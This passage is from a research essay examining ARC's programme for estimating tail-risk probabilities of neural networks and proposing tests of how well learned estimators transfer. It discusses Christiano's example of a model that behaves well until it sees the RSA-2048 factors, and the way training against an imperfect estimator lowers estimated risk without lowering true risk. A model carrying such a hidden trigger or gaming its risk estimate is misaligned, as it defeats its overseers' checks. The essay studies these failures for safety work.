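Whether an estimator carries over can depend on the input distribution. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying these frequencies, as if the properties were independent, gives a probability of 8 × 10^-12. But unkind prompts may be untrue more often than others. That correlation would come from the people who write prompts, and the model's weights may not contain it. The choice of distribution also matters because rare failures can become much more likely when the inputs change, as Hilton stressed in his talk.

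ARC's usual answer was that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi writes that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what this meant. He also expects that most models do not know, in any sense, how often they will misbehave.

Another objection, based on an example from Christiano, is that training a model to reduce its estimated risk would hardly affect some harmful plans. A model with harmful aims could behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Testers cannot deliberately include these factors in an input distribution, and a random 1,024-bit number is one of the two with probability 2^-1023, or about 10^-308. If the model also had an ordinary failure with probability 10^-12, removing the RSA trigger would change the total risk by one part in 10^296. According to Matolcsi, ARC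 acknowledges the problem and believes that it needs more sophisticated methods, but has not proposed a solution.

His main worry is that estimating these probabilities may be infeasible. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A response could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he sees no way to add up their probabilities. He also points out that ARC's first method for language models performed worse than importance sampling.

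In 2026, an ARC researcher gave a more specific account of ARC's position in a reply to Matolcsi's companion post on explanations. The researcher wrote that ARC now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system, meaning one whose inputs and environment are fully specified. On this view, facts that a model has simply absorbed from data need separate treatment only when the inputs come from an unknown distribution. For example, it should be possible to predict from a chess-playing network's weights how much losing the queen reduces its chance of beating a given opponent, and this prediction should be more accurate than an estimate from playing a number of games.

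This makes ARC's claim easier to test. It also seems to commit ARC to saying that the question about ten random words can be answered, since the prompts come from a specified distribution. The reply does less to resolve the problem of correlated prompts. ARC plans to learn simple facts about the data and then derive the model's behaviour from them, but this is not its main focus now. Earlier in the same discussion, another ARC researcher conceded that realistic safety applications cannot avoid the problem. Neither reply addresses RSA-2048.

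Whoever builds the small networks also specifies the input distribution used to compute the exact labels, so that distribution is known during training. When the estimator is applied to a deployed model, someone has to decide which input distribution to use.

### Training a network to lower its estimated risk

ARC wants to use the estimates in adversarial training. One optimiser would change the input distribution to raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe, and another would change the model to lower it. Matolcsi thinks this could be useful but warns that the estimates would have to be very reliable. Otherwise training may reduce the estimate without reducing the risk.

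Choosing among finished networks is enough to cause this problem. Suppose 1,000 networks all have a true risk of 10^-6, and the estimator's errors in the natural logarithm are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, which is a factor of about 7. The lowest estimate will typically be around 1.5 × 10^-9. Picking that network lowers the estimated risk by a factor of about 650 but doesn't change the true risk.

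Gradient descent could do more harm, because it changes the weights in whatever direction lowers the estimate fastest. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances cannot tell 20 of the triples described earlier from 60 independent signals. Training against it would remove ordinary correlations but would not tend to remove the triples, which make the event a million times more likely. The optimiser that chooses the input distribution has the opposite bias. It tends to pick distributions on which the estimate is too high, so some of the training would go into fixing false alarms.

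Wu got one encouraging result by training small recurrent networks on an algorithmic task, using a deductive estimate of their accuracy as the training target. These networks were often more accurate than ones trained with the standard loss function. But accuracy on a toy task depends on common events, so the experiment does not show whether the approach would also reduce a tail probability.

Small networks with binary inputs would allow a direct test. A researcher could train a network with 20 input bits to lower its estimated risk, and compute the true probability by exact counting after every hundred steps. At 0.2 seconds per count, 1,000 counts take less than four minutes. The researcher could then take the networks whose estimated risk fell while their true risk did not, and add them to the estimator's training set with their exact labels. Repeating this would show whether the estimator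 eventually has no exploitable errors left or keeps acquiring new ones.

### Reasons to expect some transfer

By the reweighting formula, an estimator that works layer by layer has a better chance of carrying over. Suppose a network has 30 layers, and each layer's combination of weights and incoming statistics is twice as common among the targets as in training. If the layers are independent, the whole network is 2^30, or about a billion, times as common among the targets. An estimator that treats the network as a whole would almost never have been trained on a similar one. A rule for one layer only needs examples of similar layers, which have a weight of 2.

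All layers of a transformer use the same few operations, so a rule for one layer could apply to many others. For graph networks, the corresponding requirement was that neighbourhoods in large graphs resemble those in small ones. A layer rule also has to be very accurate. If it overestimates the standard deviation by 1% at each of 30 layers, the final value is 35% too high. An event six standard deviations from the mean then appears to be 4.45 away, which makes its estimated probability about 4,300 times too high. End-to-end training can make such errors cancel, but they may no longer cancel in a different network. Separately trained corrections made Pepper's estimator worse.

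Mixing network families in the training set also helps. If the set contains k mechanisms in equal shares, no mechanism can be more than k times as common among the targets as in training, so by the formula the average loss on the targets is at most k times the training error. With ten mechanisms, a training error of 0.5 guarantees a target error of at most 5, which means estimates are typically off by a factor of about 9. The bound assumes that the targets use only mechanisms from the training set and that each mechanism works the same way in both populations.

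ARC's contest design indirectly supports using learned estimators on new networks from the distribution they were fitted to, which is the easiest kind of transfer. ARC avoided trained networks partly because it expected that contestants could spend a lot of compute fitting predictors to any fixed distribution of them, and that mechanistic methods would struggle to do better. This is an expectation rather than an experimental result.

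ARC hopes to handle trained networks by following them from their random initialization through training. According to its matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its list of weights, that lets an estimator do as well as sampling. In the time it takes to run the network n times, the estimator should achieve a mean squared error of at most V/n, where V is the variance of the output. An explanation could meet this requirement just by containing the answer, so ARC asks that the estimator do well on average over many random questions about the same network. In the "train and explain" version, a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, and takes about as long as the training.

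A record of how a network was trained can explain behavior that its final weights do not. Suppose a training program tries many random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. The record of that search explains why the network's average is high, even though nothing in its structure does. A learned estimator could use such records if its training examples included snapshots from throughout training, each with an exact label.

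The principle is still a conjecture, and it does not guarantee good estimates of rare outputs. For a probability of 10^-9 and 10,000 runs, V/n allows a typical error of 3 × 10^-7, so an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy it. ARC expects that a method that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on highly structured ones. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, for two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second layer.

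### A test with one mechanism left out

A decisive experiment would train an estimator on several mechanisms and test it on one that it had never met. Networks with 20 binary inputs and two hidden layers would be suitable, because running every input gives exact labels for any mechanism. The training set could contain five families:

- random weights, with a threshold that only the highest outputs exceed;
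- several conditions that read separate bits;
- several conditions with shared bits or a common cause;
- triples of signals that are independent in pairs but not all together;
- networks trained by gradient descent to detect a rare pattern.

The researchers would hold out each of the five families in turn for testing. For each test, they would train one estimator on 80,000 networks from the other four families and another on 80,000 networks from all five. The second estimator would show how difficult the held-out family is for an estimator trained on examples of it.

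Size and rarity have to vary separately, or nobody could tell which change caused a failure.

| Test | Mechanism | Units per layer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar networks | In training | 16 to 32 | 10^-6 to 10^-3 |
| Larger networks | In training | 128 | 10^-6 to 10^-3 |
| Rarer events | In training | 16 to 32 | 10^-12 to 10^-9 |
| New mechanism | Left out | 16 to 32 | 10^-6 to 10^-3 |
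| All three changes | Left out | 128 | 10^-12 to 10^-9 |

Biased input bits can produce the rarer events, but the training set should use the same range of biases so that the estimator doesn't face rarer events and unfamiliar inputs at the same time. To test whether the estimator handles wider networks, one can replace every hidden unit with four copies and divide the outgoing weights by four. The wider network gives the same output on every input, so its label stays the same and the estimate should too. Counting outputs to label a new network with 128 units per layer takes about two seconds.

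Within each test, the network families should have matching distributions of probabilities and, as far as possible, similar layer statistics, so that an estimator cannot infer a network's probability just by recognising its family.

The main comparison is with importance sampling. If importance sampling uses 1,000 runs of a network with 32 units per layer, or about 1.7 million multiplications, the learned estimator should be allowed the same number of multiplications for each prediction. The researchers should tune the importance sampler only on the training families, since the learned estimator has no access to the held-out family. They should also include networks whose input bits have gone through many XOR steps, because importance sampling will often fail to find the event in these networks.

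Labelling 100,000 training networks takes about 1.8 × 10^14 multiplications, as much as importance sampling would use on 100 million small networks. A learned estimator would make up for this computation only if it worked on networks that take a lot of computation to run, or on events that importance sampling cannot find.

For each family, the researchers could report how much of the possible improvement carries over:

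(loss of a constant guess − loss without the family) / (loss of a constant guess − loss with it).

If these losses were 36, 9 and 1, the share would be 27/35, or 77%. A share near zero in most held-out tests would mean the training set must cover every mechanism that matters in the target networks. A high share would justify moving on to ordinary trained transformers, for which Wu and Hilton's 5,926 labels already exist. An estimator with a share of 77% could still be less accurate than importance sampling, so both comparisons are necessary. Ideally, a separate team would build the held-out family and reveal it only after the estimator was finished.
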